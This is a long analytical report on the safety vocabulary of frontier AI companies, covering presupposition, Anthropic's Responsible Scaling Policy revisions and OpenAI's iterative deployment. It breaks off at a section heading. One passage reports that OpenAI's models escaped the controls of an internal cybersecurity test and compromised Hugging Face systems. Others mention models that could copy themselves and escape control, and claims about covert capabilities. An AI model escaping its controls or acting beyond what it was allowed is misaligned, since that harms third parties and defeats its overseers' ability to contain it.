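# The safety vocabulary of AI companies and how it shapes employees' thinking about risk

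## What a safety term can take for granted

The companies that train the most capable AI models have their own vocabulary for handling risk. They coined some of it and spread the rest. The terms appear in published policies, in chief executives' essays and in statements that employees sign. Whether these terms change how the people who use them think about danger depends partly on psychology and partly on how words work, which this report considers first.

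Three AI companies supply most of the vocabulary. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a person, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Dario Amodei, one of its founders, runs it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, makes the Gemini models. "Frontier", a word all three use, refers to the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them. Six terms recur:

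- "Responsible scaling", where scaling means training ever larger and more capable models, is Anthropic's term for tying what its models can do to the protections it must have, under what Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks.
- "Iterative deployment" is the practice of releasing models in steps and learning about safety from their use, which OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts with learning from theory alone.
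- "Preparedness" is OpenAI's name for tracking dangerous capabilities and getting safeguards ready for them, work that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out.
- "Race to the top" is Anthropic's name for competition that pushes companies toward safer practices, or, as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, puts it, for making safety something on which AI companies compete.
- "Frontier safety" is the heading under which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) deals with severe risks from the capabilities of the most advanced models.
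- "Pacing the frontier" means deliberately setting the speed at which the most capable AI advances, and it spread through a July 2026 statement that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

### Presupposition and the denial test

A sentence conveys both a point and background that the speaker treats as already settled. Linguists call this background a presupposition. In "China has stopped stockpiling metals", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Presupposition* (2011), the point is that the stockpiling is over, and the background is that China used to stockpile metals. Denying the sentence ("China has not stopped stockpiling metals") reverses the point but keeps the background. Asking "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?" keeps it too.

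Under this denial test, one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever either the first or its negation is true. An ordinary consequence fails the test. For example, the original sentence implies that China is not stockpiling now, but its denial does not.

Suppose an executive at an AI company says "We are racing to the top", and a sceptical colleague answers "We are not racing to the top." They disagree about where the company is heading, but neither has questioned whether there is a race. The encyclopedia entry lists manner adverbs among the expressions that behave like this. "Jamie ducked quickly" presupposes that Jamie ducked, so someone who disputes "quickly" still accepts that Jamie ducked. In much the same way, "racing to the top" presupposes that the company is racing.

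The example is weaker than the textbook ones, because the colleague might have meant that the company is not racing at all, and English grammar allows that reading. The noun form is stronger, because a phrase beginning with "the" normally presupposes that the thing exists. "Anthropic is not winning the race to the top" is hard to hear as anything other than a remark about a race in progress. Even so, a speaker can cancel the presupposition by adding "because there is no such race". Such denials are a problem for the theory that presuppositions belong to the fixed meanings of words, and Clapp takes up that problem in *On denying presuppositions*. Roberts and Simons prefer the neutral term "projective content" for content to which a speaker may seem committed even inside a denial, and that notion is enough here. In practice, a bare "no" leaves the existence of the race unchallenged, so somebody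 who thinks there should be no race has to say so in a further sentence.

Denying a sentence can be a misleading test of what it takes for granted when used on its own, so the encyclopedia entry recommends also turning the sentence into a question and putting it in an "if" clause. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not.

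Someone who mentions that Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy takes for granted that a policy of that name exists, but assumes nothing about whether scaling should continue. Similarly, people can live in Newcastle without assuming that the castle is new. The test is informative only when words are used with their ordinary meaning rather than as part of a title. For example, "We are not scaling responsibly" criticizes how a company is scaling but still takes for granted that it is scaling.

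Applied to "the race to the top", the test shows only that the speaker takes a race for granted. It does not show that the speaker thinks the race is unavoidable, or thinks that a careful company does good by running in it. The phrase may well bring those ideas to mind, but showing that it does takes a different kind of evidence.

### Connotation and framing

A connotation is something a word suggests without strictly implying it. For example, "responsible" in a policy's title suggests approval of the policy, but it does not entail that the policy deserves approval. A critic can therefore say "Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is irresponsible" without contradiction, whereas "Anthropic is winning the race to the top, but there is no race" is contradictory.

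In the linguistic literature, the closest parallel to a connotation is what philosophers call a conversational implicature, which a speaker can cancel without contradiction. "The knave stole most of the tarts", another of the encyclopedia's examples, suggests that he left some, yet the speaker can add "in fact, he stole them all". Connotations can be cancelled in a similar way, but they can still influence readers. A reader who notices "responsible" in a title can discount it as advertising, while one who doesn't notice it may come away with a more favorable view of the policy. We can't tell from the grammar whether a flattering word or a buried assumption affects people's judgment more.

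A framing effect occurs when different wordings of the same facts lead people to different judgments. For example, a shopper might buy yoghurt labelled "90% fat-free" but not the same yoghurt labelled "10% fat".

### How listeners come to go along

An assumption can enter a conversation without anyone stating it. The best-known account of how this happens is *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), in which the American philosopher David Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game. A baseball game has a score at every moment, and the score determines what counts as correct play. A conversation also has a kind of score, which includes whatever the parties currently take for granted and determines what they can acceptably say next.

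Conversation differs from baseball in one respect, which is central to the paper. A batter who walks to first base after three balls, when the rules require four, has broken the rules, and the score does not change to make the walk correct. In conversation, the score tends to change so that what was said becomes acceptable. If someone says a thing that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition comes into existence, "provided that nobody objects". Lewis called this the rule of accommodation. If you tell a stranger that all Fred's children are asleep, you both then talk as though Fred has children. Adding "and Fred has children" would be peculiar, because the first half of the sentence has already introduced that presupposition.

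A new employee might be in a meeting where someone asks how the company can keep the race to the top going. Nobody has asserted that there is a race, but any helpful answer accepts that there is one, at least for the length of the meeting. The newcomer can object, as a listener in Lewis's paper might interrupt talk of the king of France with "But France has three kings!" That would mean stopping the discussion to dispute something no one said. Lewis noticed that speakers can exploit this, as when each of two debaters tries to get the other to join in presupposing parts of his case.

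Through accommodation, speakers can present new information as old, but only if it is not contentious or otherwise remarkable, as the encyclopedia entry points out. People who did not know you had a sister will accept a passing mention of her, but they would question a mention of your giraffe. In company vocabulary, the assumption that there is a race should pass most easily among people who already believe it, who are also the people whose thinking it can change least. Teaching notes from MIT, *Philosophy of Language*, raise a related doubt about Lewis's rule. A listener might fill a gap with the assumption that a sentence requires, but nothing in the rule implies that she would give up a belief she already held. If a term's presupposition has any influence of its own, that influence is most likely to appear among people who had not yet formed a view.

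People can also go along with an assumption without believing it. Lewis wrote that the parties to a conversation take things for granted, "or at least they purport to", and may do so only for the sake of the argument. An employee who answers the question about the race may only be purporting to accept its assumption.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People can easily move from an observation about a company's words to a conclusion about its staff without separating the three different claims involved.

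Whether a safety term assumes something is a question about language, so a competent speaker can check it with the denial test, without interviewing anyone.

Another claim is that using the term leads people to believe the assumption. A match between what employees say and what they believe would not establish this, because the belief may have come first. For example, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. If so, people who already found the company's outlook plausible were more likely to join, and they would have learned its vocabulary afterwards. Testing the claim requires either an experiment that varies the wording or evidence about the same people before and after they picked up the term.

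The last assumption is that people who use the term support the strategy, meaning the company's account of why building advanced AI in its chosen way lowers risk. In Amodei's account, Anthropic builds carefully, publishes its safety techniques and risk analyses, and draws other companies into matching it, so the world faces less danger than if Anthropic did not exist. Someone can be certain that AI companies are racing and still think this account is quite wrong. People who believe in the race can favor different responses to it. The July statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes companies and countries under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Its signers concluded that the US government should support an international effort to build tools for pacing. Amodei starts from much the same pressure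 and argues both for taking part and for slowing down together.

People can also use the same phrase for different plans. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to make models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that companies halt training. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses "pacing the frontier" for collective action among companies combined with government measures that shift incentives and help with monitoring. In their statement, the employees ask for the means to set the pace, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. Someone who says "we should be able to pace the frontier" might favour any of these, or might want a complete halt and use this phrase because it is more likely to get a hearing.

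### Four questions for each term

A safety term's origin matters because a phrase from a company's own policy was chosen for different reasons than a phrase from a letter that employees signed.

The denial test can show what a safety term takes for granted, and it applies to sentences that use the term as well as to document titles. Anything still taken for granted when the sentence or title is denied is a presupposition, as opposed to a connotation, which the term only brings to mind.

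When a company has a name for one course of action and no name for its rival, the rival may slip out of attention. Lewis describes a similar shift in conversation. While a cat called Bruce dashes about the room, "the cat" means Bruce, but as the talk turns to Albert, a cat in New Zealand, "the cat" comes to mean Albert, even though Bruce is still in plain view. The obvious candidate for an overlooked option is a unilateral pause, in which one company stops training or releasing models whatever the others do. Every name leaves almost everything unnamed, so an omission is worth noticing only if somebody had seriously proposed the missing option, and people have been proposing pauses in AI development since at least 2023.

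The names of AI companies' safety policies have lasted longer than the texts behind them. Anthropic released the first version of its policy in September 2023, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. In that breach, OpenAI's models escaped the controls around an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company that rewrites its rules may have learned something, so a new version under an old name is not in itself a failure. A safety term has kept its meaning through such events if the promise that gave it that meaning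 is still in the document.

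## "Responsible scaling": a name that assumes scaling continues

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on September 19, 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, credits the company with publishing the first framework of this kind. Anthropic did not develop the idea alone. A week later, ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and is now called METR, explained the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* and wrote that it had been consulting with several parties about such policies. The group credited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with much of the content and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with "framing and language". Karnofsky later led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the policy's best-known promise.

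METR hoped the policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. The phrase suits that aim because a company that considers the danger remote can adopt a policy on "scaling" without conceding much, while someone who fears a catastrophe can insist on the word "responsible". Politicians had already picked up the idea, and METR cited a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary.

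METR defined an RSP as a document that specifies what level of capability a company is "prepared to handle safely" with its current protections. It also sets out when continuing to deploy or scale would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR used "scaling" broadly to include bigger models, better tools, better prompting and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model).

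### How an if-then commitment works

The early policy rested on what Anthropic calls if-then commitments. If a model gains a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and if they aren't, the company waits. For biological weapons, the procedure goes like this:

1. The company describes a capability that would make a model dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
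2. It decides which protections such a model needs. METR gave two: users cannot get the model to help with a weapon, and security is strong enough that no malicious actor can steal the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy.
3. It tests its models at set intervals. Anthropic at first allowed three months between full rounds of tests, then moved to six in 2024, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams toward frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones.
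4. If a model has the capability and the protections are ready, the company carries on.
5. If the protections are not ready, the company holds back. In METR's example, a company that could not prevent misuse would keep the model out of use even among its own staff. A company that could not prevent theft would stop developing further models with that capability until its security improved.

In May 2025 Anthropic turned on the protections it had tied to this threshold, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Building the protections was feasible, but establishing whether a model had crossed the threshold was much harder. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show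 that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out before the trial ended. It applied the protections as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. A company can therefore make an if-then commitment sincerely and still not know whether the condition has been met.

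Responsible scaling, as written, did allow for stopping. METR wrote that a company might commit to an indefinite pause for capabilities as extreme as the potential to cause human extinction. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, had sections titled "Continue Deployment and Further Scaling" and "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". The policy's name mentions only scaling, which the second outcome would restrict.

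### What critics heard in the name

In October 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, debated the policies with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in a written dialogue called *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*. Habryka thought the name suggested three things he believed were false: that how responsible a company is depends mainly on how fast it scales, that scaling responsibly is clearly possible, and that an AI company should keep scaling by default. He thought the name implied that responsible scaling was possible because the policy would otherwise have nothing to govern.

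He also quoted James Payor, who wrote on Twitter that the name implied "there's no reason to just stop", that responsible scaling is possible, and that the policy's basic categories are not open to revision. Payor otherwise liked the content, but he thought these assumptions were "seemingly deliberately there to make it harder to coordinate an AI stop". METR thanked people for help with framing, so somebody thought about the wording. But this is poor evidence of that motive, because METR wanted to win over supporters of a moratorium too.

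The denial test separates these complaints. "We're scaling responsibly" presupposes that the company is scaling, which in 2023 was plainly true.

It is harder to tell whether the phrase assumes that scaling can be responsible. When a company says it is scaling responsibly, a critic can answer "No, you aren't, because nobody can," so the company's claim does not presuppose that responsible scaling is possible. The phrase does carry that assumption when it refers to something that supposedly exists. "Our responsible scaling has gone badly" and "Our responsible scaling hasn't gone badly" both assume that there has been some. Habryka's question about what the policy would govern is a good one, but it concerns what a company must believe for its policy to have a point. Readers infer that belief from the company's decision to adopt the policy, so in the title the assumption is closer to a connotation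 than a presupposition.

"Responsible scaling" also connotes that scaling continues by default. A company could announce that the responsible amount of scaling this year is none without contradicting itself, but the phrase would fit awkwardly. A company that has stopped for good is not scaling responsibly, just as someone who never drinks is not a "responsible drinker". The best version of the complaint is probably that the policy allowed for stopping, but its name describes only companies that haven't stopped.

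Habryka's point about speed is weaker. A building's fire safety policy does not imply that fire is the only danger there, and METR had defined scaling by what models can do, without reference to speed. Payor's worry about fixed categories concerns the document more than the phrase, and Anthropic has changed the categories. In 2024 it stopped using "AI Safety Level" for models and kept it for sets of safeguards, and in 2026 it stopped listing the safeguards for future levels in advance.

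By putting "responsible" in the policy's name, the company had in effect evaluated itself. A commenter on *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a later LessWrong thread, objected that it is for people and governments to evaluate whether the scaling is responsible.

METR's definition arguably assumes more than the name does. Habryka pointed out that a company can specify only what level of capability it thinks it can handle safely, because reality determines what it can actually handle. Greenblatt agreed that the definition needed the word "claim". The assumption remains even when the definition is negated: "The policy doesn't specify what level of capability the company can handle safely" still suggests that such a level exists and that somebody could have specified it.

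The original version of *Responsible Scaling Policies*, by ARC Evals (now METR), called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes. Some readers worried that METR would seem to treat conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could reliably achieve one. On October 26, 2023, METR revised the opening in response to reader feedback but kept the name "responsible scaling". The new opening said that widespread adoption of high-quality RSPs would significantly reduce risk compared with "business as usual", and that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

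### What other names would have assumed

Payor suggested "AGI Scaling Policy", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The name drops the flattering adjective and specifies what the company is scaling toward. But it takes scaling for granted as much as the original does, and it adds the assumption that AGI is the destination. Payor recommended the name as more honest, and it may be, but it is hard to see how it would make a stop easier to coordinate.

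Habryka preferred the name "Conditional Pause Commitments". Under that name, companies would state when they would stop scaling and when they would resume, and other people could criticize the conditions. The phrase "Anthropic's conditional pause commitments" presupposes that Anthropic has made some, and it brings to mind a company that stops. But a company that has promised to pause under certain conditions keeps scaling until those conditions arise, so Habryka's proposal keeps one of the assumptions he disliked. Greenblatt thought the term was better than "RSP" but noticed that it left out the protections, which matter because when a company should pause depends on which protections it has. He tried adding "including Countermeasures" and decided that this made the name terrible.

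Habryka also had a plainer idea, that METR could ask companies for "Scaling Policies" and then advise on which would be responsible, leaving that judgment to someone other than the company. OpenAI, meanwhile, was using "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which leaves out "responsible" but still implies that development will continue, much as "scaling" does. Any company that names a policy after its main activity will have this problem, and an AI company was unlikely to choose a name that implied it might stop building AI.

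### Whether the name was worth fighting over

Greenblatt conceded that the term "invokes false stuff". He did not think this was very bad, though he said he might be underestimating the importance of names. He cared more that companies wrote their plans down. Once a policy is public, outsiders can argue that it is insufficient, and employees can point to it when they object internally or blow the whistle.

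Habryka agreed that written plans would help, but he feared the policy would quiet Anthropic's critics before it bound the company to anything. Anthropic had put off defining the safeguards for ASL-4, the level at which a model might be able to copy itself and escape control, and Habryka called this an IOU. If Anthropic never defined them, he expected that too many safety researchers would by then depend on good relations with AI companies for the field to object.

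The two men roughly agreed on the odds. Greenblatt thought there was about a 60% chance that Anthropic would spell out ASL-4 tests and some specific protections within two years, provided that no model reached ASL-3 in that time. Anthropic activated ASL-3 first, so the forecast can't be cleanly evaluated. In March 2025, shortly before that activation, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests by the time it developed models at the current level, reasoning that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. In February 2026, it described its higher levels as still largely undefined.

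So Habryka was right to doubt that Anthropic would keep its promise. He seems to have been too pessimistic about whether critics would object, since many people complained when the company rewrote the policy in 2026. They could complain because Anthropic had put the old promise in writing, which supports Greenblatt's argument.

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger welcomed the campaign for an AI pause but thought it lacked a coherent policy position. He considered good RSPs a concrete proposal and a necessary first step. If he was right, leaving "pause" out of the name does little harm, because the policy includes one. Akash Wasil thanked him for the clearest account of RSPs so far but remained disappointed. He compared the companies' pitch to a request to keep scaling and be trusted to figure things out, branded as a "nice catchy thing called Responsible Scaling".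 Like Habryka, he worried about a bait and switch. Habryka thought advocates were praising an ideal RSP, while the only real one was Anthropic's, which he thought had no teeth.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano defended voluntary policies but did not regard them as a substitute for regulation. He argued that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's made key protections more urgent and made a pause more likely if the company could not put them in place quickly. He thought that a durable, well-enforced global pause would reduce risk further, but he doubted that it was practical and did not want it to be the only option. His argument depends on the threat of a pause being credible and hardly at all on the policies' name.

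In *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong*, Simeon Campos called RSPs a nice attempt at committing to specific practices, but expected the framework to do harm by default. He proposed building instead on the risk management used in other industries, which usually begins with identifying hazards and deciding how much risk is tolerable. Those decisions then determine what a company may build. A name taken from that tradition would have assumed that there is a risk to manage and left open whether to scale. Anthropic moved a little in this direction with version 2.0 of its policy, which borrowed from "safety cases", the structured arguments that engineers in other industries write to show that a system is acceptably safe.

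Greenblatt later reviewed his side of the dialogue and found he had become more cynical. He wished he had said that AI companies probably won't pause unilaterally, so any hope for voluntary RSPs rests on building consensus about the risks or motivating companies to develop protections. In 2026, Anthropic's own assessment was that its RSP had pushed it to build better safeguards and that other companies had adopted similar frameworks, but that the thresholds had mostly failed to create a consensus about danger.

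### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined an RSP in its opening sentence as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic had measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, omits this language. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause.

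Anthropic also stopped specifying the protections for capabilities two levels ahead. It had planned to meet a security standard designed to stop states from stealing model weights, regardless of what other companies did, but this became a recommendation for the whole industry. It had also promised to make a written case once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. This too became an industry-wide recommendation, and it now applies at a higher threshold. Anthropic weakened its promises about the future, which had been the main purpose of an if-then commitment, but did not lower any protection already in operation.

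The new policy replaces the old one's single set of commitments with two lists. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the other covers what it thinks every frontier company should do. Two kinds of document fill some of the gap. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that are explicitly not binding, and Risk Reports, due every three to six months, give Anthropic's reasoning about how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks.

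A company can still act on a non-binding goal. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people who find such weaknesses. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on October 6, 2026. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

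The Risk Reports work differently from if-then commitments. Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an argument made in numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) is low. Outsiders can dispute each claim, much as Greenblatt had hoped, but Anthropic would not be obliged to stop anything if it lost the argument.

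Two promises to delay remain, in an appendix. Both apply only to models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. These promises keep the old if-then form, but their conditions now depend on Anthropic's competitors as well as its own models and protections.

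### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses. The total risk depends on every company at the frontier. If one company paused to improve its protections while the others went ahead, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, but it gave up the promise because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

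Anthropic also said that its tests could not show convincingly that a model was dangerous, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It added that one company might be unable to build some of the planned protections. The most extreme example was security against the most capable state attackers, which RAND, a research organization, describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to reach, but it says it rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund report another argument, that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly protections or a pause.

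METR had already described the collective action problem in 2023 and suggested that companies write an exception into their policies. If a company believed that its rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, it might continue scaling itself, but it should then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. This exception would allow a company to scale unsafely, and admit it, under a policy with "responsible scaling" in the title.

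Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic widened the exception to its promise. In the first version, the exception covered an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the second, it applied if another developer would soon pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, so the promise had always been conditional, but Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and failed to correct people who took it that way.

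Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, but softened as they studied the details. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. They also think Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation. But they had never expected the company to pause, and they prefer honesty about its constraints to a promise it would not keep. This last argument is persuasive up to a point, but it partly assumes its conclusion. As they point out, a public promise makes it harder for a company not to pause, so removing the promise makes an already unlikely pause less likely.

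### Why the name could survive the change

Versions 3.0 to 3.4 all keep the old title, and there are ordinary reasons for this. Employees, regulators and rival companies knew the policy by that name, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees it. Anthropic had also said from early on that it would revise the policy.

Still, a different name might have been harder to keep. Nothing in "responsible scaling" refers to a pause, a condition or a promise, so Anthropic could remove the central promise without making the title false. If the policy had been called "Conditional Pause Commitments", the title would have described a short table in an appendix after the same revision, and readers would have asked which pauses it meant. This is a better argument for Habryka's proposal than the one he made in 2023. He was mainly concerned with whether the name suggested true things, but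 a name can also be useful because it embarrasses the company if the policy stops matching it.

This does not show that the name misled anyone. People who believed that Anthropic had promised to pause could have got the idea from the opening sentence of version 2.2, which very nearly said so, or from the company's staff. Evidence that the name misled people would have to come from those who knew the title but had not absorbed the text. There are probably many such people, including some at AI companies, but the document's history cannot show what they believed.

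Anthropic still paused after removing the promise. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even where the policy did not require it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. Twenty days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

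## "Iterative deployment": a name that assumes mistakes can be corrected

"Iterative deployment" is OpenAI's term for releasing models in steps, learning what goes wrong when people use them, and fixing it in the next model. Anthropic wrote its first policy to decide in advance what it would do if a model turned out to be dangerous, but iterative deployment assumes that nobody can foresee enough to do that. OpenAI's practice goes back to GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, and people who worked on that release now disagree about what it was an example of.

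### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the trained model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and released a much smaller version instead. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. The announcement contained no plan to release the larger versions in steps.

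That plan appeared in May, in an update to the same page. OpenAI called it "staged release" and defined it as releasing a family of models gradually, so that people could study each one and discuss its effects. The first public version had 117 million parameters and the May version had 345 million. OpenAI also shared the two largest versions with outside partners. Before the May release, it considered how easily people could generate coherent text with the model, how soon others would build something similar, and what evidence it had of actual use.

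OpenAI released a third version in August, along with a report. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI thought the process was worth repeating and had learned from it about possible malicious uses. Some others showed similar restraint. Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's timeline, decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model. OpenAI released the full model in November. Larger models from other developers were available by then, but OpenAI kept to its plan because it wanted to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

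Staged release had two features that are easy to lose when a company applies the idea to a series of new models. OpenAI had already trained the largest GPT-2 when it released the smallest, so it could examine the strongest version in private while the public used a weaker one. In a series of new models, what the company learns from one release has to apply to a system that nobody has built yet. OpenAI also published GPT-2's weights, which it could never take back, so it had to take any precautions before each release. Models that run on the company's own servers, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are easier to change or withdraw afterwards.

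### The March 2025 account

Six years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI presented its handling of GPT-2 as an example of outdated thinking. The company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, a company could prepare only by practicing, and it would treat weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, a company makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

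OpenAI bases its policy of iterative deployment on a forecast that AI will progress gradually. If each step is small, the current model resembles the next one, so lessons from one apply to the other, and no single mistake is very large. OpenAI adds that society gets time to adapt and people get the benefits sooner. It described the release of ChatGPT as a Rorschach test, because people who expected a sudden jump to AGI thought the release had set safety back, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

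The rest of the document is more careful than the slogan. OpenAI lists an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible outcomes. It says that a model's risks might one day be unacceptable even relative to its benefits, in which case the company might restrict the model to trusted users, or release only tools and technologies that the model had developed. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, even though its plan for making the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

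### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, co-wrote the February 2019 announcement and is listed first on the May update that introduced "staged release". He praised most of the 2025 document but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) quotes him as saying that GPT-2's release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

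The posts from 2019 mostly support him. In February OpenAI worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. But OpenAI's later account has some basis. The company withheld the model at first and regarded the exercise partly as practice. It expected safety concerns to grow, and in November it hoped its test case would help the developers of "future powerful models". Wanting to practise before dangerous systems arrive does not require believing that they will arrive suddenly, but OpenAI conflated the two ideas in 2025.

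Brundage's other complaint is more relevant to how employees think. He felt that the passage set up a burden of proof under which concerns are alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies acting on them. Without that evidence, in his words, "just keep shipping". Readers could draw that lesson from the GPT-2 example. If the caution was outsized because no disaster followed, then only a disaster could have justified it. But there might also have been no disaster because the caution worked. By the time OpenAI released the full model, researchers had had nine months to study it and its smaller versions.

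OpenAI didn't state any such rule, and elsewhere in the document it says the best time to act is before risks fully materialize. Brundage is criticizing what the example suggests. A new employee who knows GPT-2 mainly as the time the company worried too much may be quicker to discount the next worry, whatever the official policy is. That seems plausible, but neither the document nor Brundage's criticism is evidence that it happened.

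### What has to be true

The sentence "We are not deploying this model iteratively" still takes for granted that the company is deploying it. The denial test doesn't show that the term also presupposes that mistakes can be corrected, since a critic could describe a string of disastrous releases as iterative. However, "iterative" implies another round, which is possible only if the last one left people able to try again. The strategy behind the term also requires that progress is continuous, that failures show up in use, that people can undo them, and that people learn from them before the next model arrives.

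OpenAI argues for continuity on the grounds that models have steadily become more useful. Danger need not rise as steadily, because a slightly better model may get past a barrier that stopped all the earlier ones. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

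Many failures become obvious when people use a model, but some may never look like failures. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), describes a future in which companies solve the technical problem of alignment but people still gradually lose control. Competition pushes them to give AI systems more and more authority, because each increase works well locally. Every release in that scenario could look like a success to the company that made it.

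Whether people can undo a failure depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI can withdraw a model from its own servers or block a type of request, but it can't recall weights that somebody has copied or a pathogen that a user has made and released. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, complained to Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behavior before a company has dealt with it.

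A company partly controls when it learns its lessons. It takes time to notice a failure, understand it and find a remedy. If the next model is already in training when the problem is found, the company can patch that model, delay it or carry on, though competition makes delay expensive.

### An illustration with invented numbers

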